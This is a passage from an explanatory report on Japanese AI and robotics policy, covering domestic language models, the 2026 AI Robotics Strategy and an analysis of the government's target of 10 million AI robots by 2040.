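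The National Institute of Informatics set out to train an openly available model with 175 billion parameters on text that was about half Japanese. It described the goal as a model in the class of GPT-3, which OpenAI had already introduced in 2020.

METI reports that one developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. It says another spent less than 100 million yen on models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters that surpassed GPT-4. METI names neither the developers nor the tests. The second description fits ABEJA, a Tokyo company that continued the training of Qwen, a model released openly by the Chinese company Alibaba. This was a sensible use of a small budget, but the approach depends on foreign companies continuing to release their model weights, and the 2026 model project is meant to reduce that dependence.

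### Sarashina and PLaMo

Two companies went furthest in training general language models from scratch in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, makes Sarashina. In 2024 it published a version with 70 billion parameters, and later that year a larger one that combines eight models of that size and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that also designs processors, makes PLaMo. People from both companies now work at Noetra.

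The development of PLaMo shows how Japanese ambitions changed. In its first GENIAC project, Preferred Networks' subsidiary Preferred Elements set out to build a 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound, and to test training one with a trillion parameters. The target for the next project was at most 30 billion. Preferred Networks planned to use language models to produce better training data, and hoped the smaller model would beat its 100-billion-parameter predecessor on three tests of Japanese. In programming, it aimed to beat Llama 3 Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of an open model from Meta. These goals suited a company selling affordable models to Japanese businesses, but did not include overtaking the best American systems. SoftBank similarly planned to sell companies a 70-billion-parameter version of Sarashina, though it had trained a model several times larger.

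If METI's summary is right, the best Japanese models were competitive with the foreign models of 2024 in Japanese, but less so in general reasoning and programming, where the American developers had far more computing power. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It had released GPT-5 by August 2025, five months before METI's slides still compared Japanese models with the older ones. The ministries' AI Robotics Strategy states plainly that Japan has fallen behind in the contest of scale, in which companies spend enormous sums on computing and train models on text from the web.

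GENIAC was already moving away from that contest. Its later projects include models for drug discovery, local climate planning, customer support and self-driving cars, and by January 2026 METI was presenting the whole programme as support for specialised models. METI had also added a category for robot foundation models, whose subsidy covers robots and staff as well as computing. AIRoA, founded in December 2024, was organising a shared pool of robot data. Members who use its data or models are expected to contribute a certain amount of new data. METI notes that American and Chinese companies tend to keep their data private.

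### The AI law and Basic Plan of 2025

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act commits the state to supporting AI research and use, and it created an AI Strategy Headquarters that is led by the prime minister and includes the whole cabinet. It places few demands on AI developers and contains no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can issue guidance, and it expects companies to cooperate. The Act's most practical consequence was that it required the government to write a national AI plan.

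The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, and a second followed in July 2026. The first plan's four headings were using AI, creating it, making it trustworthy and adapting society to it. Under the heading on creating AI, the government called for domestic models and for physical AI. NEDO's founding document for the new model project also cites the plan's support for energy-efficient models, which matter because Japan imports most of its fuel. METI acted on the plan in January 2026 by asking its expert panel to consider a domestic model for video, images, sound and physical properties that could support robot AI. This idea became Noetra's commission.

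The request reflected a belief that Japan had lost the contest in language models but could still compete where workplace data matters. The ministries call the shift towards physical AI a once-in-a-thousand-years opportunity. They are counting on factory data, Japan's precision components and its experience of keeping machines running safely.

Japanese officials were already arguing in 2015, before the country's disappointment with language models, that data from robots in use would drive the next wave of innovation. In 2019 the expert panel wanted makers and users of machine tools to collect and analyse data from physical objects. The argument is more credible now that AI can learn from such data, but collecting it requires working robots, or at least sensors and good records. Japan's factories have plenty of all three. Its care homes, shops and building sites have far fewer robots, because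 the earlier strategies did not put them there.

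## The AI Robotics Strategy, January to June 2026

The AI Robotics Strategy is the government's attempt to get robots into the workplaces that its 2015 and 2019 plans failed to reach. Under those plans, the government funded development first and hoped that buyers would follow. Now the ministries want to support makers and buyers at the same time and use data from the first robots to improve the next ones.

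### From an outline to an adopted strategy

METI began work on the strategy in August 2025 with a panel of about ten experts led by Kensuke Harada, a robotics professor at Osaka University. The panel met four times in about a month, and METI published an outline on 8 October. The outline covered self-driving cars and drones, but the ministries later left these out because their markets, technology and rules differ too much from those of other robots.

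For 2026 METI formed a larger panel, again under Harada, with members from industries that would have to use the robots, such as farming, construction, retail, hotels and security. It met online on 21 January, 13 February and 12 March. The panel was to draft the strategy and the liaison conference of ministries to decide on it, according to slides from the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), *第１回AIロボティクス戦略検討会議（令和8年1月21日開催）の概要* (2026). The conference must also check progress and update the roadmap every year. Its first meeting in January, the March meeting that adopted the strategy and the May meeting that amended it each lasted half an hour, so the panel's minutes are a better guide to the arguments.

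The ministries conceded in the text of 26 March that they had prepared the roadmap quickly, and promised to revise it in the spring in line with the investment roadmaps that the growth strategy council was preparing. The main differences between the March text and the amended text of 27 May are as follows.

| | 26 March | 27 May |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 16 | 18, with medical care and with restaurants and food manufacturing |
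| Robots in the stated goals | No number | About 10 million by 2040 |
| Market goal | Over 30% of the world market, or 20 trillion yen | Unchanged |
| Government purchases | Disaster response, construction, defence | Research added |
| Safety certification | Ministries will study a scheme | Ministries will also tie it to subsidies |

The ministries added a target of 10 million robots to a strategy they had already designed, but kept most of its measures the same and set out no larger programme of support to reach the target. METI released the revised strategy on 30 June, almost five weeks after the ministries agreed on it.

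### The goals and the 60 trillion yen forecast

The ministries set three goals. The first is for Japanese companies to take more than 30% of the world market for multi-purpose robots by 2040, which would place Japan beside the United States and China. The second is for workplaces in Japan to adopt about 10 million AI robots by the same year. The third, which has no numerical target, is to keep the economy growing and essential services running while the population shrinks.

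The market goal is worth 20 trillion yen because the ministries expect the whole market to reach about 60 trillion. They cite no source for that forecast in the strategy, but METI's slides for the January meeting include it as a curve that rises steeply from around 2030, which METI credits to the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. The slide has no title, year or method for the McKinsey forecast, so it is unclear from the slide whether 60 trillion yen is McKinsey's central forecast or an optimistic scenario, and whether it includes software and maintenance as well as machines.

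The market METI forecasts has hardly begun to develop. On the same slide, METI puts the 2022 world markets for industrial and service robots at a combined 3.6 trillion yen, so the new market would have to grow to almost 17 times that size. Japanese makers would have to increase their sales by about 19% a year for 18 years to go from roughly 0.86 trillion yen in 2022 to 20 trillion. The categories do not match exactly, so these comparisons are approximate.

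The 30% share is a better test of the policy than the 20 trillion yen figure. If the world market reached 20 trillion yen, Japanese companies could take 30% of it and still sell only 6 trillion yen of robots. A company that had built factories based on the larger figure would then have far too much capacity. The forecast matters to investment decisions, but METI has given companies little information to check it.

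### Supporting makers and buyers together

Makers waited for orders while buyers waited for lower prices, which hampered the ministries' earlier plans. To prevent this, the ministries will help makers pay for development and production, and will try to raise demand through subsidies for buyers, rules and, in some fields, the government's own orders. Each installed robot should then produce data that makes the next version more useful.

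Drinks shelves in shops are a good example. Jin Tomioka heads Telexistence, a Tokyo company that rents out robots for a monthly fee. He told the panel, according to METI's minutes of the January meeting, that its robots for stocking drinks were going into shops on a scale of several thousand. These robots do only 5 to 6% of a shop's total work. One turn of the government's cycle would go roughly like this:

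1. A shop rents a robot to fill its drinks shelves. From time to time a person steers the robot by remote control, and Telexistence records the movements.
2. Engineers sort and label the recordings and use them to train a robot foundation model. They test it in simulation and in a mock shop.
3. The new model lets the robot do a second job, such as filling other shelves. The shop now gets more hours of work for its monthly fee.
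4. More shops rent the robot. Telexistence orders parts in larger numbers, which lowers the cost of each machine, and shops that could not afford the first version can afford this one.
5. The additional robots produce recordings from more shops, and the engineers begin again.

Telexistence has shown that the first step can work commercially, but not yet that the later steps can. It developed the drinks robot before generative AI reached robotics, and it chose the job because older technology could do it. Shops were willing to rent a robot for one narrow task, and the government is counting on data to widen the range of tasks robots can do.

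Telexistence is now working on humanoids that serve customers at the till, which Tomioka said makes up about half of a shop's work. A robot that did all of that work reliably would save about nine times as much labour as the drinks robot. The company is testing several AI models for this, including its own, one from the industry body AIRoA and one from an American company. But Tomioka warned the panel in February that tills would be hard to automate soon, largely for non-technical reasons, and that cooking might come first.

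Sakuma, a panel member from the retail trade, described a target of cutting shop work by 30% by 2030, but said that robots were still too expensive to pay for themselves. He wanted shop chains to cooperate on stocking shelves, where they do not compete, so that makers could sell the same robot to all of them. Cooking was different, because a chain might want its own machine to distinguish its food. To cooperate, chains would also have to agree on matters such as cleaning standards and product data, which now differ between companies.

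### Who owns the data

The cycle depends on companies sharing what their robots record, as AIRoA already expects of those who use its data or model. AIRoA also needs real workplaces where it can keep collecting data and testing models, according to its slides on livestock farming, *畜産におけるEmbodied AIの活用可能性* (2026).

Harada told the panel in March that companies regard training data as a valuable asset and are wary of giving it to outsiders. METI's officials worried about free riders, companies that would use a shared model without contributing. According to the March minutes, the officials wanted contracts that reward companies that take part.

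Under its contracts, Tomioka's company, Telexistence, keeps the movement data from remote control, and it doesn't hand the data over directly. But he thought recordings of ordinary work, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, were not especially secret. He would be willing to contribute if he could mask confidential parts and got better models in return. A domestic model would also appeal to him if it removed the usage fees and data restrictions that came with foreign models. His comments are more direct evidence of demand for a domestic model than the government's general appeals to sovereignty, though they come from one company.

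Even with generous sharing, there might not be enough data. Tomioka said a robot needs a huge number of recordings to learn a single pattern of work, and he considered the cost of collecting them the greatest obstacle in shops, factories and logistics. He proposed a "data foundry", a large facility that would produce the recordings with customers' help.

### What the experts praised and doubted

Panel members broadly welcomed the draft in March. Yasuhiko Hashimoto, president of Kawasaki Heavy Industries and chair of the Japan Robot Association, liked that it built on Japan's industrial robots. Others approved of its emphasis on domestic parts and its distinction between what robots can do soon and what needs longer research. Members from the user industries were pleased that the ministries treated laws, training and working routines as part of the problem.

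Their most serious doubts concerned priorities. Tasaka, who spoke for logistics, asked whether the state wanted to spread robots to relieve the labour shortage or to concentrate money on gaining a technological lead. The February minutes record no direct answer. The two aims can require different purchases. A care home that is short of staff this year needs whatever robot works and is cheap, possibly a Chinese one. If the aim were a national technological lead, the home would wait for a Japanese robot or pay more for it. The ministries adopted both aims without explaining which would take priority when they conflict.

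Tomioka argued that the state should concentrate its support much more, working closely with one or two committed companies in an industry where robots could spread quickly instead of organising cooperation among many. Segawa, another member, also asked for concentrated investment and for early successes that would attract private money. METI's officials agreed in February that they needed to narrow the choice of fields, but the ministries adopted 16 in March and expanded the list to 18 in May. METI said it would not subsidise every field, because robots should spread without subsidies where they can. Spending could therefore still be concentrated, but the strategy does not show where the money would go.

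Opinions also differed on what robots can do now. The ministries expect robots to patrol and carry things first, and to do delicate work with their fingers only after about 2030. Tasaka thought this division did not fit logistics, where placing goods neatly is already important and difficulty varies from task to task. Segawa warned that a robot that succeeds in a demonstration may be far from useful in daily work. The security industry's representative described current patrol robots as little more than moving cameras, because they cannot open doors to check locks or investigate a smell of smoke.

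Harada questioned whether every job needs AI. Conventional automation can handle tasks that hardly vary, and Japan has too few AI engineers to waste them on such work. He would reserve AI for tasks that vary too much for fixed programming but that current models can handle. Yumie Kubota of the robot maker Yaskawa saw the same shortage among system integrators, many of whom know robots but not AI. The ministries plan to retrain integrators and bring software companies into the business. They also want tools that let a shop manager instruct a robot in ordinary language, which would free specialists for safety and more complicated installations.

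### Support for makers and a first customer in government

The ministries promise to help robot suppliers, especially startups, with research, product development, trials, factories and maintenance services. They want makers to develop robots with "teaching customers", employers who explain how a job is done in practice and test each version until it is ready for regular use. The ministries plan to give the most support to the most promising early projects. They also want startups to have finance that continues from the first product to large-scale production.

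METI's comparison with foreign startups shows the need for finance. Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, raised more than 150 billion yen in September 2025 alone, while Japan's Telexistence had raised a little over 27.5 billion yen in total. Unitree, a Chinese maker, was selling a humanoid for $5,900. Such prices are possible partly because makers of electric and self-driving cars have already paid to mass-produce batteries, cameras and other sensors, which has made these parts cheap. That should lower costs for Japanese robot makers too, but it gives them no advantage over Unitree.

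The policy package for the May meeting includes support for factories that make robots and their most important parts: motors, sensors and reducers (gears that convert a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement). The package gives no amounts. The ministries also want to strengthen the design of chips used inside robots by giving Japanese designers cheap access to expensive software and ready-made circuits.

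The ministries also return to the earlier plans' idea of modular robots with shared interfaces. This time they would also standardise data formats and the way companies argue that a robot is safe. Companies could then specialise, with one designing robots, another manufacturing them under contract and an integrator installing them. Established makers still have little reason to open their systems to competitors.

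On the demand side, the ministries distinguish trials from regular use. They would support trials mainly to collect data and improve models. Once a robot is ready, they would reduce the risk for large customers that commit to repeated purchases. Public bodies would provide steady early orders in disaster response, construction, defence and research. Under the plan for fire brigades, which is the most detailed, brigades test robots in trial operations, and those that prove useful and safe go on to model projects and then to regular units. The defence ministry is to expand research, let the Self-Defence Forces try robots, and consider larger purchases.

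Public orders give makers some certainty, but they may not lead to a cheap robot for shops. A fire robot must survive heat, water and smoke, and Ito, the panel member for the fire service, asked for durability and simple controls before advanced AI. A supermarket robot would not need much of that engineering. Both kinds of robot could still use the same motors, navigation software and shared interfaces, so the benefit depends on how much of the design makers can reuse. The ministries have not said how many robots public bodies will buy.

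The target of 10 million does not require the robots to be Japanese. Ishida, who represented construction, said Chinese robots were spreading rapidly on building sites and called for aid to Japanese makers of carrying and security robots. Harada feared that removing obstacles for buyers would bring in large numbers of cheap foreign machines, and he wanted measures to protect the domestic industry, including checks on software security. The certification scheme that the ministries intend to tie to subsidies could help. Without a condition of this kind, Japan could meet its adoption goal but miss its market goal.

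### The planned centre of excellence

The ministries want to bring research, testing and training together in one centre of excellence. It would recreate factories, warehouses and harsh settings such as disaster areas and nuclear plants being decommissioned. Robot makers, integrators and large customers would run robots there in realistic numbers. Computers at the centre would store the data, train models and simulate the same workplaces.

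With the two parts together, engineers could let a warehouse robot drop boxes in the imitation warehouse without delaying anyone's deliveries, correct the model on the centre's computers and try again the same day. The centre would also assess safety, help to write standards and hold competitions for students. Panel members had asked for something similar. Segawa, for example, wanted a prominent centre with a recognised leader, close to real workplaces.

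The government has been much less specific about how it will build the centre. Neither the strategy nor the policy package gives a site, a budget or an opening date. Akazawa's statement of 30 June listed a "core AI robotics hub" among the things METI would establish, also without those details. Japan already has the robot test field in Fukushima that followed the 2015 strategy, but the ministries do not say in their plans whether they would extend it or build the centre elsewhere. A remote site suits dangerous tests, but small companies could take part more easily if the centre were near factories and universities.

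### Rare earths and robot motors

In 2026 China made it harder for Japanese companies to obtain some materials that robots need. In January and February it announced export controls aimed only at Japan, and on 29 June it added a further ban that covers rare earths. China's commerce ministry justified the June ban by alleging that the organisations listed in it had helped strengthen Japan's military. The same day, China also added Japanese names to a separate watch list, which brings stricter checks. Akazawa called the measures unacceptable and demanded that China withdraw them.

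The controls can also hurt companies that face no outright ban. Akazawa said Japanese companies had suffered from slow export permits and long customs inspections. He did not mention robot makers specifically, so harm to them is a likely risk rather than a reported loss.

The risk comes from the magnets in robot motors. Small, powerful motors usually contain permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare earth. Manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to keep the magnets strong when the motor gets hot. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals. A motor without rare-earth magnets is generally larger or heavier for the same force. This can be a bigger problem in a robot than in a pump, because a robot has to carry its own motors and needs one for almost every joint. At ten motors each, roughly enough for a wheeled robot with one arm, 10 million robots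 would need 100 million motors.

Panel members disagreed about how to secure the supply of parts. Kawaharazuka, a robotics researcher, wanted urgent support for Japanese motors, batteries and lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. He also wanted subsidies to help Japanese products win their first customers. Tomioka thought aid for parts would achieve little until somebody sold finished robots in large numbers, because motor makers need customers. His argument is persuasive for ordinary times, when orders bring down costs, but weaker if foreign suppliers suddenly stop exporting parts, since robot makers cannot wait several years for a new parts industry. The ministries chose to support both robots and parts.

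The strategy's measures for parts do not extend to rare earths. A new motor factory in Japan would reduce dependence on Chinese motors, but it would still need magnets made with these metals. Stockpiles could cover a short interruption in supply, but a longer one would require mines and refineries outside China, motors that use less of the scarce metals, or more recycling. Fujii, the panel member for waste management, pointed out that sorting robots could help to recover metals from discarded products. Those robots would also need motors, and the amount of metal they recovered would depend on how many old magnets people had thrown away.

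## The target of 10 million robots by 2040

Japan's ministries want workplaces to introduce about 10 million AI robots by 2040. METI expects about 63 million people to be working that year, so there would be roughly one robot for every six workers. A draft action plan that the government presented on 8 December 2026 includes a target of 350,000 robots by 2030. The cabinet is due to adopt the plan by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026).

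### Which robots count

Humanoids are only one of the types of robot that count toward the target. The definition in the AI Robotics Strategy includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled platforms, as well as autonomous robots that both move around and handle objects. Some foreign coverage was misleading on this point. Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040*, for example, described a plan for "a vast number of humanoid robots".

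The mistake is understandable, because METI described the future market as centred on humanoids in its slides for the January expert meeting. It mentioned four-legged robots and mobile manipulators (robot arms on moving bases) only in a note.

It is unclear which machines count toward the target. The strategy defines a "multi-purpose robot", but the target is for "AI robots", and the ministries have not said how much a machine must be able to do, or how autonomous it must be, to qualify. A robot that only cleans shop floors might count as an AI robot without being multi-purpose. The implementation roadmap also covers milking, welding and painting, which fixed machines can do. It lists drones among the robots that inspect power stations, although the strategy leaves drones to other policies.

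The ministries intend to track progress against the targets, so they will need a rule for which machines count as AI robots. The target would be much easier to reach if the rule included floor cleaners and delivery carts, because ten million of those would be a large but fairly ordinary purchase. No country has come close to having ten million robots that can switch between jobs.

### The numbers for each field

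The roadmap gives these targets for the 18 fields.

| Field | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (many products in small batches) | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Logistics (warehouses and delivery) | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Care | No number | 700,000 |
| Civil engineering and building (two fields, one joint target) | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |
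| Shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, farming, forestry, waste, disaster response, police, defence | No number | No number |
| Restaurants and food manufacturing, medical care | Roadmap to follow | Roadmap to follow |
| **Sum** | **347,000** | **6,850,000** |

The 2030 sum is so close to 350,000 that the December target is almost certainly that sum rounded up. The government has therefore not changed its planned pace for this decade since the spring.

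The field targets for 2040 add up to 3.15 million fewer robots than the national target. That gap is larger than the target for any single field, and eleven fields have no number for 2040. Shipyards, forestry crews, fire brigades and police forces are too small to use many of the missing robots, so most would presumably go to restaurants and food factories, hospitals, farms and hotels. The ministries promised to publish the roadmaps for food and medical care later. The December target leaves room for only about 3,000 more robots in 2030, so it cannot include large early numbers for either field. The policy package for the May meeting nevertheless includes a promise to meet the target for each of the 18 fields.

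According to a note in the roadmap, the ministries calculated the field targets on the assumption that they could fully use all the policy resources they need. The targets are therefore estimates of what might happen if the government got the money, staff and rule changes it wanted, not forecasts of what employers will buy. The ministries do not explain how they arrived at the numbers.

Some of the targets are close to government estimates of worker shortages. METI expects factories to be short of 2.06 million production workers in 2040, and the manufacturing target is 2.21 million robots. The health ministry expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers, and the care target is 700,000 robots. If the ministries based the targets on these shortages, they assumed that one robot does nearly the work of one person.

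METI's employment forecast implies a much lower figure, with AI, robots and better-trained staff together doing the work of about 2 million people by 2040. Spread over 10 million robots, that is at most a fifth of a worker each. METI settled the forecast before the ministries adopted the robot target, so it may be based on far fewer robots. But a fifth of a worker is not unreasonable for a robot that carries trays or patrols a car park. Today's drinks-stocking robots do only 5 to 6% of a shop's work, so the number of robots is a poor guide to how much labour they would save.

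### Eight simpler tasks before 2030

The ministries divide physical work into three kinds: patrolling, moving things, and work done with the fingers. They want robots to do the first two by about 2030, because existing technology is close to good enough and a slow or slightly clumsy robot can still be useful. They chose eight tasks of these two kinds that many industries share. For each task, the rollout starts in a few workplaces where robots are already arriving and expands to others once engineers have solved the problems specific to those workplaces.

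| Task | Where robots start | Where they go next |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection outdoors or in half-open places | Building sites, security patrols | Power stations, shipyards, fields, disaster areas |
| Inspection indoors | Security patrols | Hotels, greenhouses, record-keeping in care homes |
| Carrying outdoors or in half-open places | Short trips within construction sites | Parcel delivery, livestock farms, forests |
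| Carrying indoors | Factories, warehouses | Hotels, greenhouses, meals in care homes |
| Cleaning | Shops | Building sites, cattle sheds, care home rooms |
| Loading and stacking goods | Warehouses | Factory loading bays, military depots |
| Handling objects | Whole cases in warehouses, drinks in shops | Factory parts, other groceries, harvesting, waste sorting |
| Welding, painting and machining | Factories | Shipyards |

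The ministries expect robots developed for one workplace to be adapted for the next, as with robots that carry things indoors. In a factory or warehouse, a robot moves goods along known routes among trained staff. To work in a hotel, it must also ride in lifts, stay connected where the Wi-Fi is weak and cope with suitcases that guests leave in corridors. In a care home, it must give way to frail people and get a meal onto a resident's table. The developer reuses most of the earlier machine each time and pays only for the additions.

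This is a sensible way to use scarce engineers, but simple tasks and finger work overlap more than the timetable suggests. The roadmap lists serving meals for this decade, although it acknowledges that putting the meal on the table takes finger movements. A robot that patrols a power station can read a gauge, but it needs fingers to turn a valve, press a switch or open some of the doors on its route. Until it has them, a person has to accompany it or do those tasks afterwards.

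The jobs that robots are due to take on later are often the ones employers most want to fill. Nearly 62% of supermarket companies report a shortage of part-time till staff, but till work comes after 2030, later than stocking drinks and cleaning floors. In factories, the later jobs include assembly, packing and resetting machines for a new product. Resetting matters a great deal to small manufacturers because they change products often.

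### Why legs and hands remain hard

Wheeled robots already work well on flat floors in orderly places, but they struggle to choose a route outdoors or in cluttered buildings. The roadmap describes two typical failures: a robot stops because it can no longer work out its location, or it keeps making detours because it misjudges whether it can get through a gap. Both happen when the robot's surroundings no longer match its map, for instance because somebody has left a pallet in the aisle.

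Legs would let a robot climb stairs and cross rubble, but the robot would also have to keep its balance. A two-legged robot that stops at the wrong moment in a stride falls over, possibly onto someone, so it can't safely stop whenever its software fails to work out what to do, as a wheeled robot usually can. The ministries still regard route-finding and stable walking as unsolved for legged robots, even in simple surroundings. Many sites also need a person to set the robot up beforehand and help it occasionally, which uses up some of the labour it saves.

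Hands are probably the bigger obstacle, since most paid manual work depends on the fingers. Conventional robots avoid the problem because an engineer picks or builds a gripper for one object, such as a suction cup for cartons, and programs the arm to use it. These robots are fast and accurate but can only handle that object. Robots controlled by AI can handle more variety, but they mostly grip something, move the arm and let go. They are also slower and less consistent.

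According to the roadmap, when AI robots do use their fingertips, it is mostly for tasks they can retry. A robot folding a towel can start over if a corner slips, but it can't undo the damage if it squeezes a ripe peach too hard or strips the thread of a screw. To avoid such damage, the robot must sense force as well as see the object, and adjust its grip within a fraction of a second. Videos of people at work are poor training data for this because they show where fingers go but not how hard they press.

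The ministries want to build special datasets and models for precise work, and to have AI control the arm and hand as one system. They also plan to reduce the need for such work in some settings. In small factories, for example, they want to replace old machine tools with ones that perform several steps in one go, so that workers and robots have to move and clamp the part less often.

### From 350,000 to 10 million in ten years

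Going from 350,000 robots in 2030 to 10 million in 2040 means multiplying the number by almost 29. The yearly growth rate *g* follows from

350,000 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 10,000,000,

which gives a *g* of about 40%. On average, Japan would have to add 965,000 robots a year.

That average doesn't show how late most of the robots would arrive. If growth held steady at 40% a year, Japan would add about 140,000 robots in 2031 and 2.8 million in 2040. It would have only about 1.9 million in 2035, so even a government that was on schedule then would have four-fifths of the 10 million left to add in the last five years. A government that was far behind could claim that rapid growth was about to begin, and there is no published target for 2035 to check its progress against.

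Japan had about 387,000 industrial robots in 1995 and around 300,000 in the early 2010s. The 2030 target would require about that many AI robots in roughly four years. Factories around the world now buy roughly half a million industrial robots a year, and Japan would need almost twice that many AI robots every year during the 2030s. The manufacturing target looks especially demanding because it is nearly six times the 1995 fleet and applies to small-batch factories, which tend to have less money and fewer engineers than carmakers.

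China's stock of industrial robots grew by about 38% a year for four years in the early 2010s, close to the 40% Japan would need. But those were proven machines doing familiar jobs, and Japan would have to keep up a similar pace for ten years with machines that are still in development.

Makers of humanoids plan to grow much faster than that. A table in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides covers nine models, five American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. The Chinese company Unitree made 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and aims for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026. UBTECH, also Chinese, made 1,079 and aims for 10,000. The American company Figure AI plans to produce 100,000 over four years, and the Chinese carmaker XPENG has announced a million for 2030. If XPENG managed even a tenth of that, supply would hardly limit Japan's 2030 target. But Boston Dynamics is planning a factory that can build 30,000 robots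 a year, and Japan would need the output of 32 such factories to meet its average yearly need in the 2030s.

The table lists no Japanese humanoids. Japan could certainly build robots in such numbers, since it makes around eight million cars a year, and cars are much larger machines. But it has not yet started, so anyone who wants humanoids soon will mostly have to buy them from abroad.

### What 10 million robots would cost

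Robot prices vary so widely that any total is only an illustration. The Norwegian company 1X offers its home robot, NEO, for $20,000, which the Cabinet Office's table appears to list under Figure AI by mistake. The table lists Tesla's robot at $20,000 to $30,000. At $20,000 each, 10 million robots would cost $200 billion, or about 33 trillion yen. Unitree's G-1, which is 1.27 metres tall and sold mainly for research, costs $13,400, and at that price the total would be $134 billion. At the $112,000 price of UBTECH's factory humanoid, it would be $1.1 trillion. Simple carts and floor cleaners might bring the average price well below $20,000.

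These sums leave out replacements. If a robot lasts eight years, which may be generous for a machine with so many joints, Japan would have to buy 1.25 million a year after 2040 to stay at 10 million. That would cost $25 billion a year at the same price. Buyers also have to pay for installation, maintenance and links to other equipment, which the roadmap describes as a considerable expense in logistics, hotels and infrastructure.

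A robot's price matters less than the labour it saves. 1X also offers NEO on subscription for $499 a month, or about 82,000 yen, which equals the pay for about 28 hours of work at Japan's fiscal 2021 average of 2,885 yen an hour. At this rent, a robot would pay for itself if it reliably saved seven hours of work a week, not counting the cost of setup and supervision. Ishida, who represented construction on METI's panel, said in the February meeting that robots have to cost less than the labour they replace, and that the cost has to suit the size of the site.

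South Korea's first large order suggests that robots for demanding public work will cost far more than $20,000. *경제8단체 "AI로봇 공공보급 환영…피지컬 AI 강국 첫걸음* (권, 2026) reports that the country has approved 310 billion won to supply AI robots to public bodies such as the police, fire service and military, beginning with about 1,400 robots in 2027. If the whole sum pays for those 1,400 robots, each costs about 220 million won, or well over $100,000, but the money may also cover software, training and repairs. South Korea aims to have 15,000 public-sector robots by 2030. Japan's 2030 target is 23 times as large, though it also covers private employers.

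Japan's security companies face a smaller version of this problem. Most are small, and according to the roadmap they come under pressure to buy expensive Japanese robots on grounds of economic security. They usually rent robots by the month, but subsidies mostly help with the initial purchase. The ministries are considering support for rentals, which would also help small employers in other fields. Without that support, the security target, a 27-fold increase between 2030 and 2040, looks like one of the hardest to reach.

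### What robots can do in late 2026

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, in which Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but it involved the kind of handling work that Japan's ministries want robots to do by 2030. The success rate is also higher than the 90% that the Japanese startup Atom hopes to reach in familiar conditions by 2029, though the tests differ.

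Whether 96% is good enough depends on who deals with the other 4%. If the figure applies to each part and the robot packs one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. One factory worker could easily look after several such robots, but a night nurse in a care home could not keep leaving residents to help one. Errors also add up over longer jobs. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 96% of the time would complete all ten in only about two out of three attempts.

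In a second, more general test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a model that is not a dedicated robot controller, and it suggests that models are gaining the ability to plan physical tasks as their general intelligence improves. But the success rate is far below what an employer would accept, and a simulation leaves out worn motors, slippery packaging and other problems that robots face at work.

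Deployments in Japan are more modest. Telexistence's drinks robots still do only one job. In September, a wheeled humanoid called D1 carried dishes on a tray in a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). Toyota has put Digit, an American humanoid, to work at one of its plants in Canada rather than in Japan.

Battery life is another limit. The humanoids in the Cabinet Office's table run for two to five hours on a battery. To cover an eight-hour shift, a robot needs charging breaks or a battery change, so an employer may need two robots for a job that appears to need only one. The extra robots would help Japan reach 10 million, but not in the way the government intends.

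### The case for and against the target

Prime Minister Takaichi restated the target on 12 November, when she met companies that work on physical AI. In remarks published by her office, she argued that robots would work alongside people rather than take their jobs. She said they would also take over heavy and dangerous tasks and relieve labour shortages that are worst outside the big cities.

There is a good case for such a high target. Robot makers invest in factories when they expect orders, and a national target supported by several ministries gives them some reason to do so. Robot models are also improving quickly, so a target based only on what machines can do in 2026 would soon seem too low. The Cabinet Office quotes an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to the work of about 12 million people.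 If that is roughly right, Japan could use 10 million robots, although much of the saving would come from software.

The main doubt about the target concerns workplaces more than technology. Yasuhiko Hashimoto of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, who broadly supports the strategy, told METI's panel in March that companies cannot bring in robots just by adding AI and must also reorganise the work. A software update can improve a model everywhere at once, but a small builder, a family-run inn and a care home each have to clear corridors, rearrange shifts and find someone to take charge of the machine. Even if robots become capable enough by 2032, employers would have only eight years to make those changes in millions of places. Japan also missed its 2015 goal for service robots by a wide margin.

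The companies at the November meeting do not seem to expect the market to reach the target alone. They asked for support from development through mass production, and for several years of help with deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *高市首相、フィジカルAI企業と官邸で意見交換* (2026). Takaichi told Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for the growth strategy, to reflect their requests in the action plan.

The 2030 target looks more achievable than the 2040 one. Reaching 350,000 robots by 2030 would take fast buying and a broad definition of an AI robot, but most of those robots would do tasks that robots can already do or nearly do. The 2040 target depends on robots that can do work requiring dexterous fingers. Stocking drinks alone would not take shops from 70,000 robots to 1.53 million, and small factories will not need 2.21 million machines that only carry and weld. If robots with dependable hands reach ordinary employers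 in the early 2030s at something like $20,000, growth of 40% a year is conceivable. If they arrive in 2036, Japan would have to install most of its 10 million robots in four years to meet the target.

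## The domestic AI model: what is to be built and how it will be judged

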